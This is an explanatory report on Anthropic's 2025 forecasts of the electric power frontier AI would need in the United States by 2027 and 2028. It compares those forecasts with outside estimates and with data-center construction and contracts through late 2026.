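# Anthropic's estimates of the electric power that frontier AI will need in the United States by 2027 and 2028

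## What Anthropic estimated in March and July 2025

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, published two sets of estimates of the electric power that AI would need in the United States by 2027 and 2028. Both deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable models of their day. A small number of companies build and run these models in data centers, which need power to run specialized chips and keep them cool. The best-known estimates are 5 gigawatts to train a single model and 50 gigawatts for the American AI industry as a whole. Both figures appear in both sets, but with different dates, and the 50-gigawatt figure measures something different in each.

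The first set of estimates is in a ten-page letter that Anthropic (2025) sent on March 6 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Earlier that year, the office had asked companies and the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. About one page of the letter covered energy, and the rest covered matters such as testing models for security risks and controlling chip exports. The second set is in Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a 33-page report on power and construction alone, dated July 21. In both documents, Anthropic asked the government for faster permits and grid connections. It is an interested party because it would gain from the policies it based on its own forecast.

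### Power, energy and the two uses of computing

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. It measures power, the rate at which energy is supplied or used, and energy is power multiplied by time. A site that draws 5 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 43,800 gigawatt-hours, or about 44 terawatt-hours, roughly 1 percent of annual US electricity consumption. Capacity is the most that a plant can supply or a site can draw, and real sites average less. A 5 GW data center that averaged 80 percent of its capacity would use about 35 terawatt-hours a year.

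In March Anthropic described computers "drawing" about 5 GW, and in July it described data centers with a capacity of 5 GW. For training the difference is probably small, since developers try to keep the chips busy throughout the job. It matters more that Anthropic did not say how long the job would last or whether the 5 GW includes cooling. Without the duration, nobody can use these figures to calculate the energy needed to train one model. Three months at 5 GW comes to about 11 terawatt-hours, and six months to twice that. Cooling and other overhead usually add 20 to 50 percent to IT power, the power capacity that the computing hardware needs by itself. If 5 GW is for the whole site, the hardware gets about 3.3 to 4.2 GW. If it is for the hardware alone, the site needs 6 to 7.5 GW. "Data center capacity" most naturally means the whole site, but Anthropic never confirmed that reading.

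Developers train a model by feeding it vast amounts of data and adjusting it until it captures the patterns in the data. The computation that produces one model is called a training run. Inference is running the finished model for users. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but the total computing for inference grows with each new user and task.

Training and inference also load the grid differently, and Anthropic based much of its July argument on this difference. Developers mostly train their largest models inside one data center, where they can link the chips closely, so a single site needs gigawatts of power. Inference can run in many smaller data centers near customers, which shortens response times.

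### What the figures were, and how they moved

In March, Anthropic projected that by 2027 training one frontier model would require "networked computing clusters" drawing about 5 GW. Multiplying this across the leading developers, it estimated that keeping model development in the United States would take "tens of additional gigawatts" within three years, by early 2028. Inference would require more power, but Anthropic gave no figure for it. It recommended that the federal government consider a national target of 50 additional GW for the AI industry by 2027, but did not show how it got from "tens" to 50. Its web summary of the letter also called the 50 GW a target.

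Four months later, Anthropic expected that if "the United States unlocks its energy sector's potential", it would use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It assumed that its rivals would need similar capacity. In the list of key facts at the front of the report, Anthropic left out the condition and wrote that it expected frontier training to require a 5 GW data center in 2028. It estimated that the United States as a whole would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity for AI by 2028.

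| | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier training run, 2027 | about 5 GW | 2 GW |
| One frontier training run, 2028 | no figure | 5 GW |
| Setting of the run | "networked computing clusters" | a data center |
| All frontier training | "tens of additional gigawatts" within three years | 20 to 25 GW by 2028 |
| Inference | extra, no figure | about as much as training, or more |
| National figure | a target of 50 GW of new supply by 2027 | a need for at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028 |

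The expected date of the 5 GW run became a year later, and the estimate for 2027 fell by 60 percent. The change from clusters to a data center also affects how hard it is to supply the power. Networked clusters could be spread across several sites, each with its own power supply, whereas a single 5 GW data center needs all of its power in one place. Anthropic noted that even the largest American nuclear plants produce only about 4 to 4.5 GW.

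The biggest change between March and July was in what the 50 GW figure measured. In March it was a goal for new supply by 2027, on top of whatever AI was already using. In July it was an estimate of total need by 2028, including existing capacity. The July figure is easier to build for, even though it was given as "at least" 50 GW.

The estimate is also odd to test, because 50 GW is what Anthropic thought the United States would need to sustain its lead in AI. The company wrote that the country was "on track to require" that much power, and a few pages later that the country was not on track to meet AI's needs by 2028. A total of, say, 35 GW in 2028 would not refute the estimate, because Anthropic had warned of such a shortfall. An American lead that survived comfortably on much less power would be better evidence against it.

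Anthropic did not explain the revision. The July report does not mention the March figures. Anthropic's *Investing in energy to secure America's AI future*, a post from an energy summit in Pennsylvania held between the dates of the two documents, contains no power figures. The White House released its Action Plan two days after the date on the July report. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the same day as the plan, cites both the letter and the report but does not mention the difference.

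Construction time is a likely reason for the later dates. In the July report, Anthropic estimated that a frontier data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a site meant to operate by 2028 needs its permits by 2026. On that schedule, the March letter's 2027 date would have required permits for a 5 GW site during 2025, within months of the letter. Anthropic would have seen that 2027 was too early when it worked out the schedule for the July report. This is an inference, though, and a change in the company's training plans would explain the new dates just as well.

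In March, Anthropic set a target of 50 GW of new supply by 2027, and in July it estimated American AI demand of 50 GW for 2028. Because the numbers match, retellings in the press and elsewhere can easily combine them into a forecast of 50 GW of demand by 2027, which Anthropic did not make. A similar mistake combines the March date with the July wording to give a single 5 GW data center in 2027, a year for which the July figure is 2 GW. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) correctly reported the March proposal on the day of the letter as an additional 50 GW that Anthropic wanted by 2027. But it described this as enough to run a large city, which understates it, since New York City draws only around 10 or 11 GW at its summer peak.

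### From one training run to 50 gigawatts

In its July report, Anthropic estimated that frontier training in the United States would need 20 to 25 GW by 2028. It assumed that "a handful" of American companies would each need a 5 GW data center for their most advanced training run, so the total implies four or five companies. Anthropic added that many experts expect inference to use roughly as much computing and energy as training, or more, but it did not give a combined total for the two.

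With *n* developers, and *r* for the ratio of inference power to training power, the total is

5 × *n* × (1 + *r*) gigawatts.

If inference uses as much power as training (*r* = 1), the total is 40 GW with four developers and 50 GW with five, so "at least 50" is the top of that range. For 50 GW to be a minimum, there must be five developers with inference using at least as much power as training, or four developers with inference using 1.5 times as much (*r* = 1.5). With five developers and *r* = 1.5, the total is 62.5 GW.

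*r* could exceed 1. Anthropic pointed out in its post on the Action Plan that the newest reasoning models do better when they have more computing for each task, which raises both the computing used for each answer and the number of answers. The sum also covers only one giant run per company and omits smaller models, experiments and every AI firm outside the leading handful.

Other assumptions push the total up. The sum assumes that every leading company reaches 5 GW in the same year, although Anthropic made even its own 5 GW training run conditional on energy reform. It also counts training and inference capacity separately, but a company that trains on a cluster for some months and then serves customers from the same chips needs less than the two added together. The total changes by many gigawatts depending on how much hardware companies can share in this way, which Anthropic did not discuss.

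The sum makes 50 GW plausible but does not establish it as a minimum. Anthropic derived its 50 GW differently, by combining outside forecasts of AI and data-center demand with an American share of almost half of the world's data-center power. The bottom-up figures come later in the report, which uses them to divide the demand between training and inference.

### Why Anthropic expected training to grow

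The estimates rest on Anthropic's claim that the capabilities of AI models "continue to grow predictably" as developers put more computing and energy into training them. In the Action Plan post, Anthropic called this pattern scaling laws and said that the computing, energy and data used in training define how capable a system is. When researchers plot models' errors against the computing used to train them, the errors fall along a smooth curve, and each tenfold increase in computing brings a broadly similar proportional improvement.

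An AI company that can predict the gain from a larger training run has a reason to pay for it, and so do its competitors. Chips do more computing per watt every year, but the largest runs have grown faster than chips have improved, so these runs need more and more power.

A scaling law relates capability to computing, but it does not predict how much computing anyone will buy in 2028. A forecast of 5 GW for that year also requires the power of current runs, the rate at which companies enlarge them, and the rate at which chips become more efficient. Anthropic published none of these. The July figures give only the resulting growth, from 2 GW in 2027 to 5 GW in 2028, a factor of 2.5. At the same growth rate, a frontier training run in 2026 would need 0.8 GW.

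Anthropic based its claim about capabilities on public data and on internal research that it did not publish. Its footnotes on power demand cite other people's estimates. The company noted that its projections agreed with those of other developers and experts, who expected a 5 GW data center for a single model between 2028 and 2030. Anthropic's own date, 2028, is the earliest in that range. Outsiders can check the public trend, but they have to take on trust whatever Anthropic knew from planning its own models. That knowledge may well be the most valuable part of the forecast, since few organizations have trained models at this scale.

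Anthropic has kept to the underlying view. In the prospectus for its stock offering, it told investors that its frontier models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, October 2026).

Anthropic has been less consistent about the numbers. In a post on electricity prices, which Business Today's *Anthropic pledges to cover electricity cost increases linked to AI data centres* (2026) dates to February 11, 2026, it wrote that training a single frontier model "will soon require gigawatts of power" and that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW "over the next several years". Anthropic left out the earlier figure of 5 GW for a single training run and the 2028 date. A 2 GW run would fit the new wording as well as a 5 GW run, and "several years" could extend to 2030 or beyond. Anthropic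 did not withdraw the July figures in that post, and they remain the version with a date that can be checked against events.

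## How the estimates compare with other forecasts

Anthropic supported its figure of 50 GW for 2028 with four outside forecasts, which range from 14 GW to 132 GW. Much of the spread comes from forecasters counting different things. Three estimated AI's power needs worldwide, and one of those left out cooling. The fourth, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, covered every data center in the United States, whether or not it runs AI. Anthropic mentioned these differences and acknowledged that public estimates "vary widely", but it did not convert the figures to a common measure.

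### The four forecasts behind the July report

The lowest and oldest forecast is from Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment. In 2023 it started from 4.3 GW worldwide (AI Magazine, 2024) and assumed that AI workloads would grow by 26 to 36 percent a year until 2028, which gives 14 to 20 GW (Anthropic cited 14 to 19). That growth rate was far too low. The world already had about 30 GW of AI data-center capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to *AI energy use*, a research page by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI.

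In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) of the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast shipments of each type of AI chip and multiplied them by the power each chip needs, including its share of servers and networking. They used 1,389 watts, about twice what the chip draws alone, for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time. They compared the total with a database of more than 3,500 North American data centers and followed some construction by satellite. Anthropic cited their 2028 forecast as roughly 80 GW worldwide, including 56 GW in the United States. Both figures are for IT power. In a worked example, Patel and colleagues added 25 percent for cooling and other overhead, which would turn 56 GW into 70 GW of facility power.

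Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, extrapolated from the growth of chip production to estimate that AI will need 117 GW worldwide in 2028. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), a newsletter summary of their work, gives 68 GW for 2027 and 327 GW for 2030, which implies growth of about 70 percent a year. The estimate holds only if chip supply keeps growing exponentially, a condition that RAND stated in a passage quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. The 117 GW is the power the chips would need, whether or not that much would be available.

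The Berkeley forecast needs the most care, because its authors estimated energy and converted it to capacity afterwards. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, counted the servers and other equipment that manufacturers had shipped or expected to ship. They multiplied these by the average power of each device and added cooling. For 2028 they got 325 to 580 terawatt-hours, depending on how many AI chips arrive, how hard operators run them and how efficiently they cool them. The conversion is

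capacity = annual energy ÷ (8,760 hours × utilization).

Spread over a year, 325 to 580 terawatt-hours is an average draw of 37 to 66 GW. Shehabi and colleagues assumed that data centers use half of their capacity on average, so this energy corresponds to 74 to 132 GW of capacity. Data centers would draw only half of that on average, although Anthropic wrote that they would "operate using" all of it. At 80 percent utilization, the same energy would require 46 to 83 GW of capacity.

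The laboratory explained the assumption in its next edition, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026). Smith, Hubbard and colleagues wrote that data centers use around 50 percent of their grid connections because they need spare capacity for backup and maintenance. They added that the real rate is "not well documented", and that the generating capacity a grid must add can differ from what data centers request.

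### From world totals to 50 GW

Anthropic took the American share of "almost half" from the International Energy Agency, and that share is sound for data centers in general. Smith and colleagues estimated that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, and *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026) gives about 415 for the world, so the share was 46 percent. The table applies this share to the worldwide forecasts. For the Berkeley range, it assumes that AI servers use 55 percent of data-center energy, as Smith and colleagues expect for 2030. That figure is probably a little high for 2028, but it leaves out the cooling that those servers need.

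| Forecast for 2028 | What it counts | Published figure | Rough equivalent for AI in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric | AI, world | 14 to 19 GW | 6 to 9 GW |
| Patel and colleagues, world figure | AI, world, IT power | 80 GW | 37 GW of IT power, or 46 GW with overhead |
| Patel and colleagues, US figure | AI, US, IT power | 56 GW | 56 GW of IT power, or 70 GW with overhead |
| RAND | AI, world | 117 GW | 54 GW |
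| Shehabi and colleagues | all data centers, US | 74 to 132 GW | 41 to 73 GW |

Apart from Schneider's, these forecasts put American AI's power needs at roughly 40 to 73 GW in 2028. They support 50 GW as a round estimate but not as a minimum, since two of the four recent forecasts start below it.

The American share may be too low, because AI data centers are more concentrated in the United States than data centers in general. Patel and colleagues placed 56 of their 80 GW there, or 70 percent. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts the American share of new capacity from 2023 to 2033 at 207 of 325 GW, or 64 percent, in a scenario based on expected chip sales. Applying these shares to RAND's total would give the United States 75 to 82 GW.

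Anthropic also wrote that the United States must keep pace with global growth in AI "if it is to remain at the AI frontier". This makes a constant American share of the forecast world total a goal rather than a prediction. If American sites lack power, companies can install the chips in other countries, and the world total may stay the same. Anthropic did not show that the United States would lose its place at the frontier with a smaller share. The country could in principle host all frontier training while much of the world's inference ran elsewhere.

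### Forecasts for a single training run

Outside forecasters expected much smaller training runs in 2028 than Anthropic did. In August 2025, a month after Anthropic's report, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published *Scaling Intelligence* with Epoch AI. It estimates that the largest training runs at the time drew 100 to 150 MW, and that the largest would need 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and more than 4 GW in 2030. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives the 2030 range as 4 to 16 GW. These figures are for the peak power of the whole facility.

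The forecast combines three trends. Training computation had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI assumed that hardware would do 33 to 52 percent more computing per unit of energy each year, and that runs would last 10 to 20 percent longer, which spreads the same energy over more time. Annual growth in power is then

growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration),

or 4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20) = 2.3 at the low end and 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10) = 2.9 at the high end. Anthropic's factor of 2.5 between 2027 and 2028 is well inside that range. The disagreement is about the level. To get from 150 megawatts in 2025 to 5 GW in 2028, power would have to grow about 3.2-fold every year.

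Two other forecasts for 2028 were also well below 5 GW. RAND, again as quoted by TweakTown, expected training at a single location to need up to 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which extrapolates from a yearly doubling of power, calls a 2 GW system in 2028 "likely feasible" and projects about 9 GW for 2030. If these trends hold, a training run would first need 5 GW in 2029 or 2030. All three forecasts date from 2025 and extrapolate from existing systems, so they would miss a sudden acceleration that a developer had already planned.

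A developer could also reach 5 GW of computing sooner by splitting a training run between sites. Google and OpenAI reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and EPRI notes that developers have synchronized training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. Splitting a run fits the "networked" clusters in Anthropic's March letter better than the single data center the company described in July.

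### Newer forecasts of total demand

EPRI estimated American AI capacity at 5 GW in 2025 and projected more than 50 GW by 2030, two years later than Anthropic's estimate for the same total. A constant growth rate between those figures gives about 20 GW in 2028, but the 2025 figure now looks too low. If the United States had 46 percent of the 30 GW that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025, it already had about 14 GW. At the same growth rate, it would have about 55 GW at the end of 2028.

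Berkeley's June 2026 update is close to that. Smith and colleagues expect American data centers to use 464 terawatt-hours in 2028, near the middle of the laboratory's earlier range. At 50 percent utilization, this requires about 106 GW of capacity. AI servers would account for up to 58 GW of that if they had already reached their 2030 share. The central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, with a range of 521 to 843, and 148 GW of capacity. In early 2025 the International Energy Agency, using a similar method, expected about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030, less than Berkeley now expects in 2028. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments.

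The update gives less support to Anthropic's split between training and inference. In July 2025 Anthropic cited the first Berkeley report when it said inference would need at least as much power as training, but that report put training slightly higher, at 50 to 53 percent of AI server energy in 2028. Smith and colleagues now assume that training's share of AI server power falls from about 35 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2030, which would make it about a quarter in 2028 if the decline is steady. A quarter of 58 GW is roughly 15 GW for all training, whereas Anthropic expected 20 to 25 GW for frontier training alone. Demand could therefore reach 50 GW with far more of it in ordinary inference sites, and less in giant training campuses, than Anthropic expected.

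BloombergNEF, an energy research company, bases its forecasts on a list of announced projects and the time developers take to complete them. In July 2026 it forecast 118 GW of American data centers by 2030, 52 percent more than the roughly 78 GW it had forecast in December 2025, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects. BloombergNEF expects AI to take more than half of total capacity, which would mean more than 59 GW in 2030. Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power equipment, made a higher forecast of about 150 GW for all American data centers in 2028, up from 80 GW in 2025, according to Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026).

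Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave even larger numbers in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He estimated that the AI industry was building 10 to 15 GW of computing that year and that the amount would roughly triple annually, to 30 to 40 GW in 2027, perhaps 100 GW in 2028 and 300 GW in 2029. The figures were rough ("I'm doing the math in my head"), and he did not say how much would be in the United States. Adding his figures for 2026 through 2028 to the 30 GW that existed at the end of 2025 gives 170 to 185 GW worldwide by the end of 2028. If the United States had 46 percent of that, it would have about 80 GW, compared with the 50 GW that Anthropic had estimated earlier.

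### The case that the forecasts are too high

Utilities that overestimate demand build too much and may pass the cost on to other customers, while those that underestimate it risk blackouts (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, 2026). Sceptics think overestimates are more likely.

One reason is double counting. A developer looking for the fastest grid connection can apply to several utilities for the same data center, and each utility may then add it to its own forecast. The consultancy London Economics International (2025) found that developers have an incentive to submit these duplicate applications and that industry reports show them doing so. This is a strong objection to totals compiled from utility forecasts, but a weak one to the four forecasts Anthropic used, because none of them adds up requests to utilities.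 Shehabi and colleagues gave this as an advantage of counting equipment.

Lists of announced projects have a related weakness, because some projects will never open. BloombergNEF found that companies with no previous data center had announced 52 of the 100 largest American projects, totaling 87 GW. It considers this a risk to delivery, but one that won't necessarily lead to cancellations. The Information reported in late 2025 that many multi-gigawatt sites were years from full power. SemiAnalysis, however, said in 2026 that headlines about delays are often overblown, and forecast that American capacity additions would rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030.

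Chip supply also limits how much power data centers can use. London Economics International calculated that projected American demand would require more chips than the world's chip makers could supply, given what other countries would also buy. A year later, BloombergNEF found that expected chip sales implied 63 GW more American capacity by 2033 than it thought anyone would build, because energy would run short before chips did. Neither finding is a firm guide to 2028, because chip forecasts are unstable. Smith and colleagues report that market analysts cut their estimates of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their estimates of revenue, because buyers were moving to fewer and more powerful chips. Analysts can see orders only six months to two years ahead. The Berkeley update's estimate may also be too high, because it assumes that American data centers receive every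 custom AI chip made for companies such as Google and Amazon. Lowering all AI chip shipments by 15 percent reduces its 2030 estimate by 11 percent.

Some past forecasts of rising demand proved too high because efficiency improved. Consumption by American data centers held steady at about 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016, even as the industry grew, because companies moved their computing to efficient cloud facilities. In 2016 the Berkeley group expected this to continue until 2020, but AI servers then pushed consumption above every scenario in its study. Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of AI hardware is improving by about 40 percent a year, and the newer forecasts already include gains of this kind. Better algorithms are harder to account for. EPRI reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models with around 10 percent of the computing that similar American models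 had needed, but it saw little evidence that the benefits of larger training runs were leveling off.

Money may be a tighter limit than any of these. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic could not buy computing on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, because it would go bankrupt if that growth came even a year late. A developer that orders cautiously for this reason will need less power in 2028 than the trend in computing implies. Forecasts that extrapolate from chip production or past training runs do not account for this caution.

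## What has been built and contracted by late 2026

### The largest sites

The largest AI data center operating in November 2026, in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about a quarter of the power that Anthropic expected one training run to need in 2028. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site's IT power as 1,037 MW, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW.

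These figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that analysts infer a site's power from its cooling equipment. Chips turn their electricity into heat, and the chillers and cooling towers that remove it are large enough to measure in satellite images. Analysts check the result against permits and company statements. When they know the number and type of chips, they multiply the count by the power that each chip's server draws, which is more reliable. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which gives a range of 0.74 to 1.45 GW for New Carlisle.

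Epoch AI normally calculates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google, and by 1.4 for everyone else. The table uses these multipliers for some of the sites that have held the record for IT power and for those that Epoch AI expects to hold it next.

| Date | Site with the most IT power | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 0.24 GW | 0.3 GW |
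| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 0.40 GW | 0.5 GW |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, Colossus 2 | 0.95 GW | 1.3 GW |
| October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1.04 GW | 1.2 GW |
| February 2027 (projected) | SpaceX, Colossus 2 | 1.53 GW | 2.1 GW |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta, Hyperion | 1.68 GW | 2.0 GW |
| March 2028 (projected) | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1.93 GW | 2.3 GW |
| May 2028 (projected) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.26 GW | 2.7 GW |

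Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center in 2027, and one should exist by then. Colossus 2 would reach 2 GW in February 2027, although SpaceX shares it with Anthropic. If Anthropic meant 2 GW of IT power, the first data center of that size would open in May 2028.

The 5 GW data center is much further off. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site on Epoch AI's list, would have a little over half that much power, or 3.2 GW if its overhead is as high as 40 percent. Even if Epoch AI has underestimated the site's IT power by the full factor of 1.4, Fairwater would have only about 3.8 GW at the lower overhead.

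Anthropic's July estimate is close to an extrapolation of recent growth, but the known construction projects fall well short of it. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. It calculates that the three record sites projected for 2028 have only about half the power expected from this trend. The trend would therefore put the record at about 4.5 GW of IT power in May 2028, or 5.4 GW of facility power.

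An error in the trend may explain part of the gap. The trend rests on six records, two of which New Carlisle set by passing its own earlier record. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates within their margins of error, growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year, and at the slower rates all five future sites fit the trend. The list could also be incomplete, since Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started. Another possibility is that building is slowing down. A line fitted to all eleven points bends between the completed sites and the projected ones, and after the bend the record doubles only every 20 months. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown.

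For 2028, though, the list deserves more weight than the trend. Epoch AI found that the sites in its 2025 data took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. A 5 GW site due to open in 2028 should therefore be visible already, or very soon.

Projected dates also tend to slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. New Carlisle did so in March 2026, two months later than forecast, and Colossus 2 and Abilene have since reached about that level. Microsoft's site near Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus had not reached it by November 2026. Epoch AI also forecast in November 2025 that Fairwater Wisconsin would be fully operational in September 2027, but now expects this to happen eight months later.

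### One training run on several sites

Developers have already split training runs between nearby sites, and the same approach could in principle power a 5 GW run without a 5 GW campus. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described a hypothetical 10 GW run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fiber would connect the sites.

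In this method, called data parallelism, every site holds a copy of the model and processes its share of a batch of training data to produce proposed changes to the model. The sites exchange and combine these changes, update their copies and start on the next batch. In Epoch AI's example, each batch takes about 5 seconds, so the exchange has to finish in a quarter of a second to add no more than 5 percent to the length of the run.

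A signal crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds, so distance is only a small obstacle. The volume of data is a larger obstacle because the proposed changes to the model are as big as the model itself. Sending them in time requires a connection with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. At worst, a 100-day training run would take five days longer.

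The example is deliberately hard because it assumes that all the computing goes into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the sites must stay closely synchronized. Developers now spend much of their computing on generating artificial training data and having the model practice tasks, which is easier to spread across sites.

Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer a single campus as long as they could find enough power for one. A network of campuses has more points of failure, needs more complicated software and requires permits in several states. A future training method might also need faster links than long-distance fiber can provide.

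The known examples of training one model across several sites are modest. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, which Epoch AI might well count as one site, since its rule of thumb is that a site's buildings can be up to 10 km apart. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a mid-sized model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. By the end of that year Microsoft and Google were building linked gigawatt-scale data centers that could train one model together, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

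The two largest sites Anthropic uses, Amazon's New Carlisle and SpaceX's Colossus 2, should together have about 4.5 GW of facility power by spring 2028, almost as much as Anthropic estimated a frontier training run would need that year. But a joint run would be awkward because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips and SpaceX uses Nvidia's. SpaceX also needs part of Colossus 2 for itself.

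All of these figures are site capacities, so they are upper limits on the power of a single training run. Operators divide sites between customers and run many jobs at once, and Epoch AI reports that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Much less is known about the power of individual runs. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart based on Epoch AI's database of models, shows the largest known run drawing a little over 100 MW as of August 2026, no more than EPRI had estimated a year earlier.

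Training runs probably grew while the largest site more than doubled in size, but developers appear to have stopped publishing the details needed to estimate them. Anthropic's July figures imply a run of about 0.8 GW in 2026. Three sites could have powered a run that large, but there is no public evidence that one took place.

### The national total

Anthropic's estimate of 50 GW for the whole country looks much more likely to be right than its estimate of 5 GW for one site. Epoch AI based its worldwide figure of 30 GW for the end of 2025 on chip sales from the financial reports of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It multiplied the number of each chip by its maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The total is therefore the power that facilities would need if every chip ran at its maximum. It includes chips that buyers had not yet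 installed and leaves out chips from smaller manufacturers. Epoch AI extrapolated some of the sales for the last quarter of 2025.

The American part of this may be larger than the 14 GW implied by the country's share of all data centers. Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, which would give it more than 22 GW. That dataset covers only the systems researchers could identify, and the true share is probably between the two.

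To reach 50 GW by the end of 2028, American capacity would have to grow by about 53 percent a year from the lower starting point or 30 percent from the higher one. Recent growth has been faster. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, the power needed for each year's new chips grows by about 80 percent a year. At that rate, the United States would pass 50 GW between spring 2027 and early 2028.

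A count of actual sites gives a similar result. In late 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 AI data centers with 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it tracked in September held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing. Dividing 19.6 by 0.44 gives a world total of about 45 GW, of which the United States would have 21 to 34 GW. This is rough. The 44 percent share excludes the ten sites added since September, which makes the total too high, and the newest sites use more efficient chips, which makes it too low. Growth of 20 to 50 percent a year from the U.S. figure would be enough to reach Anthropic's estimate.

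In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated that the world would add 30 GW in 2026, which would double the stock that existed at the end of 2025.

None of this growth depends on 5 GW campuses. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the International Energy Agency counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, an average of about 540 MW each. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's Stargate program should exceed 9 GW by 2029, spread across seven American sites.

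### Anthropic's own capacity

Anthropic is growing faster than its July report implied. The report's 50 GW, split evenly among four or five companies, would give each 10 to 12.5 GW in 2028. Measured AI, a newsletter on AI construction, projects that Anthropic's capacity will rise from 1.4 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028, as quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*. Dylan Patel similarly put Anthropic at under 2 GW at the start of 2026 and expected it to have more than 5 GW by the end of the year, with OpenAI at about the same level.

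The projection for 2028 depends on contracts for about 15 GW that Anthropic had signed by October 2026. They include up to 5 GW from Amazon and about 3.5 GW of Google's chips, which Broadcom will supply from 2027, according to InterCapital. SpaceX and more than a dozen smaller cloud and data-center companies provide much of the rest.

Contracted capacity can be far from operating. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) could match only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of the 15 GW to particular sites, so outsiders cannot track construction of the rest. Some of the capacity is in Norway and Canada and does not count toward a US total. Some contracts are also easy to leave. InterCapital reports that either side could end the May 2026 SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice.

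Much of the capacity Anthropic has contracted is still to come. By the end of June 2026 the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to its securities filing as reported in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). It spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year.

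By November 2026, Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure had reached $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026). About half is due before 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026.

Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, the company leases data centers separately from the chips that go into them. Buildings and power take longer to arrange than chips but cost less, so Anthropic can reserve them early and order the chips once it knows what it needs. The plan reduces the risk of overordering that Amodei described. It also means Anthropic may hold power capacity before it has bought the chips to use it.

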